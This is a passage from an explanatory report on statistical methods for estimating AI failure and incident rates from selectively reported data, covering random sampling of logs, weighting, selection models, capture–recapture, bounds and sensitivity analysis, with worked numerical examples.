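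Researcher-access schemes could give outsiders more control. The NYU centre describes three routes to data: companies can share it, researchers can collect it or ask users to donate it, and governments can require access. Only required access can let researchers choose the sample without the consent of the company or its users. In 2023, when the centre published its article, the EU's Digital Services Act required large platforms to share data with researchers, but no generative AI company was big enough to be covered. When access depends on an agreement, the developer controls the terms, as happened when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach.

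In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, published NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Workshop participants asked who should monitor AI systems and how often, and the report lists both as open questions.

The report describes obstacles to monitoring but doesn't propose a sampling design or estimate any failure rates. Some of the participants were invited and some of the papers were found by following citations, so the number of people who raised a problem doesn't show how common it is. The workshops weren't recorded and the quotations are anonymous, so the findings are hard to check.

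### Privacy, secrecy, cost and error

Privacy is the most serious objection to random sampling, because the people whose conversations are sampled never volunteered to have a stranger read them. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. A developer can reduce the intrusion by removing names, having reviewers work inside its own systems, and releasing only totals. Sampling 3,000 sessions also exposes far fewer people than publishing a million chats.

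Even with these measures, it is unclear whether users should be able to refuse sampling. Allowing refusals would make the sample no longer fully random, and the developer should at least publish how much traffic each exclusion removed. But if users can't refuse, some may stop discussing sensitive subjects with chatbots, including people who would have received useful help.

Companies may also object that their logs contain trade secrets. But a failure rate and its margin of error reveal little about how a model works, and a developer can publish them without disclosing how many customers it has. The auditor needs the total number of sessions but can keep it confidential. Independence is harder to ensure. Lin and colleagues point out that the developer usually has the best data and a stake in the result. They recommend openness about definitions, data access and assumptions, and independent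 replication where possible. Having an outsider control the random draw would add another check without requiring the developer to publish any logs.

The work involved is a weaker objection to sampling than to most other kinds of monitoring, because reviewers don't have to read everything. At five minutes per session, one person could review 3,000 chats in about six weeks of full-time work. Agent sessions take longer to check, since each can involve hundreds of actions. If each took two hours, a sample of the same size would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. A small developer might have to settle for 300 sessions and a much looser limit.

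Classifiers make it practical to check large samples, but even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless conversations when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100 million conversations, it would flag 9,900 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones, so only about 1% of the conversations it flagged would be dangerous.

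Classifier accuracy also varies by type of failure. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier of AI security incidents on 1,200 cases that a person had labelled, at first without seeing the classifier's answers. For some categories, the classifier was wrong more often than right. An analyst who relied on its raw counts could easily misidentify the most common problem.

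Two-phase sampling corrects for these mistakes if the human reviewers are reliable. In OpenAI's study, clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so different reviewers could produce quite different failure rates from the same sample. Having two people label each session independently would at least show how much they disagree.

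## How far can statistics correct data already collected?

Random sampling requires access to a company's records, and most analysts have only the reports and logs that somebody chose to share. They can correct some of the bias in these data, but only by making assumptions about failures they can't see. Weighting makes the strongest assumption, that recorded characteristics fully explain who shared. Selection models and capture–recapture replace it with different assumptions. Bounds need almost none, but they give a range instead of a single number.

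### Weighting to known population shares

Weighting corrects a data set in which some groups appear too often. The analyst calculates the failure rate in each group, then averages those rates using each group's share of the population instead of its share of the data:

*weighted rate = sum over groups of (population share × failure rate in the data)*

Suppose heavy users supply 60% of a set of chat logs but make up 20% of users. Their conversations fail 2% of the time, and light users' fail 0.5% of the time. The raw failure rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or 1.4%. Weighting each group by its share of users gives 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 0.8%.

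The 0.8% is the average failure rate across users. If heavy users have 70% of all conversations, about 1.6% of conversations fail. The analyst has to decide which rate they want before choosing the weights.

Inverse-probability weighting extends the method to many characteristics at once, such as language, country and product. The analyst estimates each case's chance of entering the data and weights the case by one divided by that chance. Suppose the logs contain one conversation from each of 10,000 users, and heavy users had a 6% chance of sharing while light users had a 1% chance. Each heavy user in the logs then represents about 17 people, and each light user represents 100. The 120 failures among heavy users represent 2,000 failures, and the 20 among light users represent another 2,000, for a total of 4,000 failures among 500,000 users, or 0.8% again.

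Large weights make an estimate less stable. Half of the estimated failures come from those 20 light users, and if there had been 30 by chance, the estimate would have risen to 1%. Weighting also can't represent a group that never shares. A hospital that keeps all its logs private has an inclusion probability of zero, so its weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined.

A similar correction can allow for late reports. Incidents take days to months to reach the AI Incident Database (AIID), so counts for recent months tend to be too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the usual delay and scales up the recent counts. If 40% of incidents normally arrive within a month (an invented figure), a count of 12 after one month implies about 30 eventually. This accounts only for incidents that somebody will eventually report.

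Weighting fails if, within a group, the decision to share depends on whether the conversation failed. Suppose both heavy and light users are half as likely to share a failure as a success. Their true failure rates are then about 4% and 1%, and the true average is 1.6%, twice the weighted estimate. The raw estimate of 1.4% is closer to the truth than the weighted one because the overrepresentation of heavy users partly offsets the underreporting of failures. Meng's identity implies that even a tiny correlation between failing and sharing can make an estimate from a very large data set badly wrong.

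The random sample of Copilot users that Hicke and Tomlinson studied could supply population shares for weighting WildChat, the public collection of opt-in logs. Weighting by activity level alone wouldn't be enough, because even WildChat's light users resemble Copilot's heavy ones. The shares can also go out of date quickly. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, but newcomers behaved differently from early adopters, and simple factual questions fell from 62% of tasks to 49%. An analyst who used April's shares would have misweighted September's conversations.

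Incident databases are harder to weight than logs because weighting them requires knowing each group's share of all failures. *Whose Risks Count?* acknowledges that its results may differ for companies that get less press coverage. Weighting can't correct for this because nobody knows how many incidents those companies had.

### Selection models

The economist James Heckman published a method in 1979 for cases in which unmeasured factors affect both the outcome and whether anyone sees it. It uses two equations:

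*reporting: a case enters the data if g(w) + u > 0*

*outcome: y = f(x) + ε*

Here *y* is the outcome, such as an error rate, *x* is the set of recorded characteristics that affect it, and *w* is the set of recorded characteristics that affect reporting. The terms *u* and *ε* represent unmeasured influences on reporting and on the outcome, and the model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is zero, weighting is enough. If *ρ* is positive, cases with high outcomes are more likely to enter the data than their recorded characteristics predict.

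The average outcome among the cases that enter is then:

*average among reported cases = f(x) + ρσλ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *ε*. The inverse Mills ratio, *λ*, depends only on the predicted chance of reporting. It is 0.64 when that chance is 60% and 1.40 when it is 20%. The correction is larger when the chance is low because a case that was reported anyway probably had unmeasured factors strongly favoring reporting.

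Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 hospitals how many errors their AI system makes per 1,000 answers (all numbers invented). It sends a short form to half of them, chosen at random, and 60% reply, reporting an average of 4.64 errors. The other half get a long form, and 20% reply, reporting an average of 5.40. The two halves should have the same true average, so the gap of 0.76 must come from who replied. The values of *λ* for the two forms also differ by 0.76, so *ρσ* is 1. The long form's *λ* is 1.40, and subtracting 1 × 1.40 from 5.40 gives a true average of 4.0 errors. Averaging all the replies would have given 4.83.

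The length of the form is an instrument, meaning that it affects reporting but not the outcome. Suppose instead that every hospital got the same form, and that 60% of large hospitals and 20% of small ones replied. The gap of 0.76 could mean that small hospitals' systems make more errors, or that only the worst-affected small hospitals replied. A selection model can tell these explanations apart only by relying on the exact shape of the normal distribution, which nobody can check for hospitals that didn't reply.

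Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the instrument matters, using simulated data in which about half the cases entered and *ρ* was 0.9. Each method produced prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. The table shows how the methods performed where cases were least likely to enter.

| Method | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average error of the prediction |
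|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the exact inclusion probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Selection model with an instrument | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Selection model without an instrument | 40.3% | 0.778 |

*The outcome's random variation had a standard deviation of 0.5.*

Weighting did worse than no correction because it gave the most influence to the rarest cases, which selection had distorted most. Without an instrument, another version of the selection model had intervals that covered 84.7% of outcomes, but only because they were so wide. Its predictions were still off by 0.582 on average, so good coverage doesn't prove that a correction worked.

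Howe also tried the method on AI benchmark results from Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from research papers. A paper usually reports its model's scores on only some of the standard benchmarks, and Howe had no instrument to explain which ones. In eight of the 13 fits, the estimated *ρ* went to its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other five estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe treats these results as a warning rather than an estimate. Howe suggests benchmark release dates as a possible instrument, along with conference page limits, which can keep a score out of a paper without changing the score.

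For AI incidents, a change in a reporting rule could serve as an instrument. New York's duty to report begins in January 2027 and should raise the share of failures that developers report. But the instrument works only if the rule doesn't also change how often models fail, and a duty to report may make developers more careful. An analyst would do better to compare failures from the weeks just before and just after the rule takes effect, before developers have had time to change their systems.

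Editors' searches could also serve as an instrument. When an AIID editor searched Kosovo's press, he raised the number of recorded deepfakes without affecting how many existed. But he chose Kosovo because he had already noticed deepfakes there. If editors picked countries at random, the choice would be a valid instrument.

Public attention is a poor instrument for separating real changes in risk from surges in reporting, because it also rises when something terrible has happened. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search data for this purpose, but adjusting for searches could remove part of a real increase in harm.

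A selection model also needs a record of the cases missing from the data. The regulator knows which 600 hospitals didn't reply, and a table of benchmark results shows which results are missing. An incident database has no list of unreported failures, so an analyst would have to model something countable instead, such as whether each known developer reported anything in a given month.

### Capture–recapture

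Ecologists developed capture–recapture to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. The method can also estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases:

*estimated total = (incidents in X × incidents in Y) / incidents in both*

Suppose database X has 120 incidents, database Y has 200, and 60 are in both (invented numbers). X then contains 30% of Y's incidents. If X also contains 30% of all incidents, the estimated total is 120 / 0.3, or 400. The databases contain 260 different incidents between them, so about 140 would be in neither.

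The analyst also has to match the records correctly. If two databases describe the same events so differently that the analyst misses half of the 60 matches, the estimate doubles to 800.

The method has worked well with a list built from news reports. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared *The Guardian*'s list of people killed by US police in 2015 with official death certificates. *The Guardian* alone identified 599 deaths, the certificates alone identified 36, and both identified 487. This implied that both had missed about 44, for a total of 1,166. The newspaper had therefore recorded 93% of the deaths and the official system only 45%.

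The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. The AIID and the OECD's monitor probably violate this assumption badly, because both collect news reports. Suppose 400 AI failures made the news, and database X picked up 30% of them and database Y 50%, independently of each other. X would have 120, Y would have 200, and 60 would be in both. From these numbers, the formula would estimate 400 failures even if the true number were 4,000, because a failure that never made the news couldn't enter either database.

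When the chance of press coverage varies less sharply, the bias is smaller but usually in the same direction. A prominent failure tends to enter both databases, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure this dependence with an odds ratio, *θ*. It compares the odds that Y contains an incident when X has it with the odds when X doesn't. For two databases, their model gives:

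*estimated total = incidents seen + θ × (only in X × only in Y) / in both*

In the example, the total is 260 + 140*θ*. If the databases are independent, *θ* is 1 and the total is 400. If an analyst thinks shared news sources put *θ* somewhere between 1 and 4, the total is between 400 and 820, before allowing for chance. The databases can't narrow this range. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) shows that every possible strength of dependence fits two lists equally well.

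Analysts can sometimes borrow a value for *θ* from similar data. In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) reexamined a US government estimate that police killed 7,427 people in eight years. The government had assumed its two lists were independent, although 26 states relied entirely on the media to find deaths for one list. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between lists of homicides in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, using at least three lists for each country. Applying those values to the US raised the estimated total to about 10,000 and the estimated share of killings on neither list from 28% to 47%.

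A total of 10,000 corresponds to a *θ* of about 2.4. If *θ* were the same for the two AI databases, the estimate would be about 600 incidents instead of 400. But there is no particular reason to expect AI databases to overlap in the same way as lists of homicides.

Feldman and colleagues also borrowed a value, taking 0.93 from Lum and Ball as the highest correlation between lists. They seem to have misread Lum and Ball's table, where 0.93 is the share of pairs of lists with positive dependence in one country, not the strength of that dependence. The mistake probably matters little, because dependence biases the estimate less when the lists are nearly complete. If 0.93 is the logarithm of *θ*, then *θ* is about 2.5, close to the value behind Lum and Ball's total. The number of deaths missing from both sources would rise from 44 to about 112, and *The Guardian* would still have recorded 88%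 of deaths.

#### Three or more lists

With a third list, an analyst can measure some of the dependence directly. Suppose the third list contains 50 AI incidents that led to lawsuits, of which 20 are in both X and Y, 10 only in X, 10 only in Y and 10 in neither. Among these incidents, *θ* is (20 × 10)/(10 × 10), or 2, so X and Y overlap more than they would by chance.

Among incidents that didn't lead to a lawsuit, 40 are in both databases, 50 only in X and 130 only in Y. If *θ* is also 2 for them, another 2 × 50 × 130 / 40 = 325 are in neither. The estimated total is then 595, compared with 400 from two databases alone.

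This still assumes that X and Y overlap in the same way for incidents with and without a lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues show that adding lists never removes the need for an untestable assumption of this kind. Researchers often choose between models by how well they fit the data, but they can't check the fit for incidents missing from every list. In one simulation with a true total of 200,000, none of the standard models gave an estimate between 310,000 and 860,000, although every number in that range fitted the data equally well. An analyst who saw only these estimates might wrongly think the data had ruled that range out.

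A single database can also supply several lists if it records where each report came from. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) divided the International Organization for Migration's record of deaths at sea by source: UN and other international bodies, governments, non-profits and the media. From 1,562 recorded incidents, they estimated a true total of 2,170 to 2,952.

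Their model allowed the chance that an incident was reported to depend on its severity. They estimated that at least one source reported slightly more than 60% of the incidents with few deaths and about 75% of the largest ones. The record was therefore more complete for deaths (62% to 81%) than for incidents (53% to 72%). Zens and Sigman warn that media outlets repeating other sources could still make their estimated totals too low.

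Researchers could try this with the AIID, which attaches several reports to each incident, by sorting the reports into lists of news articles, court filings, company statements and research. But the database's editors mostly learn of incidents from the press and then add other documents. Few incidents would have only a court filing or only a company statement, so the four lists would be strongly dependent. The estimate would also cover only the kinds of incident that can appear in these sources.

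The most reliable solution is to make one list a random sample. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls this an "anchor stream", a small sample that researchers draw without regard to who volunteered. In its simulations, 80% of people with symptoms but only 10% of those without them volunteered for testing, and these choices did not affect who was in the anchor stream. An auditor can estimate the completeness of a developer's logs in the same way. If the developer reported 120 failures, and the auditor's random sample contains 50 failures, 15 of which the developer had reported, then the reports are about 30% complete and the total is about 400.

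### Bounds on what is missing

If no assumption about the missing cases is credible enough to give a single number, the analyst can calculate the lowest and highest values that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. For the share of failures that are severe, the starting point is:

*severe share of all failures = r × s + (1 − r) × v*

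People report a share *r* of failures, and a share *s* of those are severe. The share of unreported failures that are severe, *v*, could be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose people report 20% of failures, and 30% of the reported failures are severe (invented numbers). The severe share of all failures could then be anywhere from 6% (0.2 × 0.3), if none of the unreported failures are severe, to 86% (6% + 80%), if all of them are. The range is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of failures are unreported, so collecting more reports narrows it only if the share of failures reported rises.

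The modest assumption that severe failures are at least as likely to reach the data as mild ones can narrow the range a lot. The severe share among unreported failures then can't exceed 30%, and the overall share is between 6% and 30%. The upper limit doesn't depend on *r*, which makes it useful for AI incidents, where *r* is usually a guess.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the source. It may be reasonable for news reports, since journalists prefer to report serious harm. For company disclosures, the opposite may be true, because companies have more reason to hide serious failures. If severe failures are less likely to reach the data, the range is 30% to 86%. The assumption is also doubtful for the Agent Incident Registry, because researchers deliberately publish many harmless demonstrations.

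In the first year of US crash reports on driver-assistance systems, severity was known for 98 of 392 crashes, and 11 of those 98 were serious or fatal. The share of all 392 crashes that were serious or fatal therefore lies between 3%, if none of the other 294 were, and 78%, if all of them were. If companies were at least as likely to know the severity of a serious crash as of a mild one, the share is between 3% and 11%. That assumption seems plausible because serious crashes attract more attention.

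Wide bounds can still rule out a mistaken belief. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) studied Illinois, New York and Italy in April 2020, when fewer than 2% of people had been tested. Test results alone were almost no help in estimating how many people had caught the virus. They assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones and allowed for some false negatives, which put Italy's infection rate between 0.3% and 51%.

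That range is very wide, but it still implied that at most 8.6% of infected Italians died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) obtained much tighter bounds by also assuming a limit on how selective testing was, but acknowledged that this made them less credible. An analyst of AI incidents faces the same trade-off, and can publish the range under each assumption so that readers can decide which to accept.

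Recorded cases also set a minimum for the total number of failures, if someone checks them. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025, it found 12 and counted between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in them. Only six of the entries described individual people. Three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Taking the minimum directly from the model's output would have greatly overstated the number of documented cases.

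### How different would reporting have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts with a conclusion and asks what would have to be true for it to be wrong. For two firms with known exposure, the calculation is simple:

*true ratio of failure rates (A to B) = reported ratio × (B's reporting probability / A's reporting probability)*

In the illustration near the start, Firm A has 400 reports per million agent sessions and Firm B has 100, so A appears four times as dangerous. That ranking is wrong if A is more than four times as likely as B to report a failure. The table shows what happens if A reports 40% of its failures, which makes its true rate 1,000 per million.

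| B's reporting probability | B's true failures per million sessions | Firm that fails more often |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 250 | A |
| 20% | 500 | A |
| 10% | 1,000 | Neither |
| 5% | 2,000 | B |
| 2% | 5,000 | B |

The analyst doesn't need to know that A reports 40% of its failures, because only the ratio of the two firms' reporting probabilities affects the ranking. That ratio can be four without either firm being extremely secretive. If A is twice as likely as the other firm to detect a failure and twice as likely to disclose one it has detected, it is four times as likely to report a failure, and the firms are tied.

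Chance further weakens the comparison. With 400 and 100 independent reports, the 95% interval for the reported ratio runs from about 3.2 to 5.0, so a cautious analyst would treat a 3.2-fold difference in reporting as enough to undermine the ranking.

The analyst then has to judge whether such a difference is plausible. In drug safety, reporting probabilities differed ninefold even within the middle half of the estimates. Little comparable evidence exists for AI developers, but their monitoring and openness vary so much that a fourfold difference would be unsurprising. If A could be anywhere from half as likely to ten times as likely as B to report, the true ratio lies between 0.4 and 8, and the analyst can't rank the firms from these data. A reported ratio of 40 would be much harder to attribute to differences in reporting alone.

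The same calculation works for trends, comparing two years instead of two firms. The hidden-selection curve for benchmark rankings applies this idea to another unknown, how many private variants there could be with a published lead still holding.

### What E-values can and can't do

An E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away an association. A confounder is something that affects both of the things being compared. If one group has a risk *RR* times as high as another's, the formula is:

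*E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying E-values and Manski's bounds to incident databases to study whether more automation leads to more harm. They set out the research design but don't apply it to any data.

For a risk ratio of 4, the E-value is about 7.5. Suppose A's customers give their agents harder tasks than B's do. Hard tasks could fully explain the fourfold gap if they were 7.5 times as common at A and 7.5 times as likely to fail. If both ratios were lower than that, they couldn't explain the whole gap. Each ratio has to exceed 4 because a confounder with ratios *a* and *b* can produce a gap of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1), which is smaller than either ratio.

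If A is four times as likely to report a failure, that alone produces the fourfold gap, without any such pair of links. Citing the E-value of 7.5 would therefore make the comparison look almost twice as resistant to reporting bias as it is. Statisticians have derived versions of the E-value for selection bias, but those need assumptions about how selection works in the particular study.

The Agent Incident Registry shows how misleading an E-value can be. In its cases, real harm was about 6.8 times as common with fully autonomous agents as with agents that needed a person's approval. That ratio gives an E-value of about 13, which would be impressive in a medical study, but differences in who published each kind of case could easily explain the gap. The E-value is a sensible check on data with few missing cases, such as a random sample of logs, where differences between users are the main remaining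 worry.

### Choosing a method, or declining to estimate

The right method depends mainly on what the analyst knows about the cases that didn't enter the data.

| What the analyst has | Method to try | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared logs, and each group's true share of users | Weighting | People in the same group share successes and failures at different rates |
| A list of everyone who could have reported, and something that changed reporting at random | Selection model | The change also affected how often failures happened |
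| Two or more lists from separate sources | Capture–recapture | The lists draw on the same news, or some failures could never enter any of them |
| Reports, and a rough idea of which failures people prefer to report | Bounds | The preference runs the other way |
| Report counts and exposure for two firms or two years | Sensitivity analysis | Nobody can say how much reporting might differ |

An analyst can combine methods, for instance by weighting logs for known differences between users and then testing how far the result would change if users hid some failures. If exposure data are missing, Mengesha and colleagues' exposure and trend method can sometimes supply a rough figure. The reporting odds ratio, used in drug safety, doesn't require exposure data, but publicity about a particular product and harm can distort it.

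Public incident databases fit this table badly because they have no list of unreported failures, no random influence on reporting, and sources that overlap heavily. For most of them, the analyst can give a verified minimum count, bound the share of severe cases, or state how different reporting would have to be to change a conclusion.

Sometimes it is best to give no estimate. Kumar and colleagues decline to use their registry to estimate how common failures are, how risky a company is, or how well safeguards work. Its largest block of records comes from one independent research site, companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible, and people rarely report safeguards that worked.

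Mengesha and colleagues treat the decision to abstain as a finding, because a regulator learns from it that existing evidence can't establish even the rough size of a harm. A range well within their limit of a factor of 100 can still be useless if it includes opposite answers. If the true ratio between two firms could be anywhere from 0.4 to 8, a buyer choosing between them learns nothing from the midpoint, and publishing that midpoint would encourage people to treat it as a ranking.

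An analyst should also decline to give an estimate if the question is about a group with no chance of entering the data, such as hospitals in a set of public chat logs. No correction can recover that group's failure rate, even if it works well for other groups. The analyst can still say which missing fact would make an estimate possible. For a comparison of two firms, that might be each firm's reporting probability, measured by a completeness audit instead of guessed.
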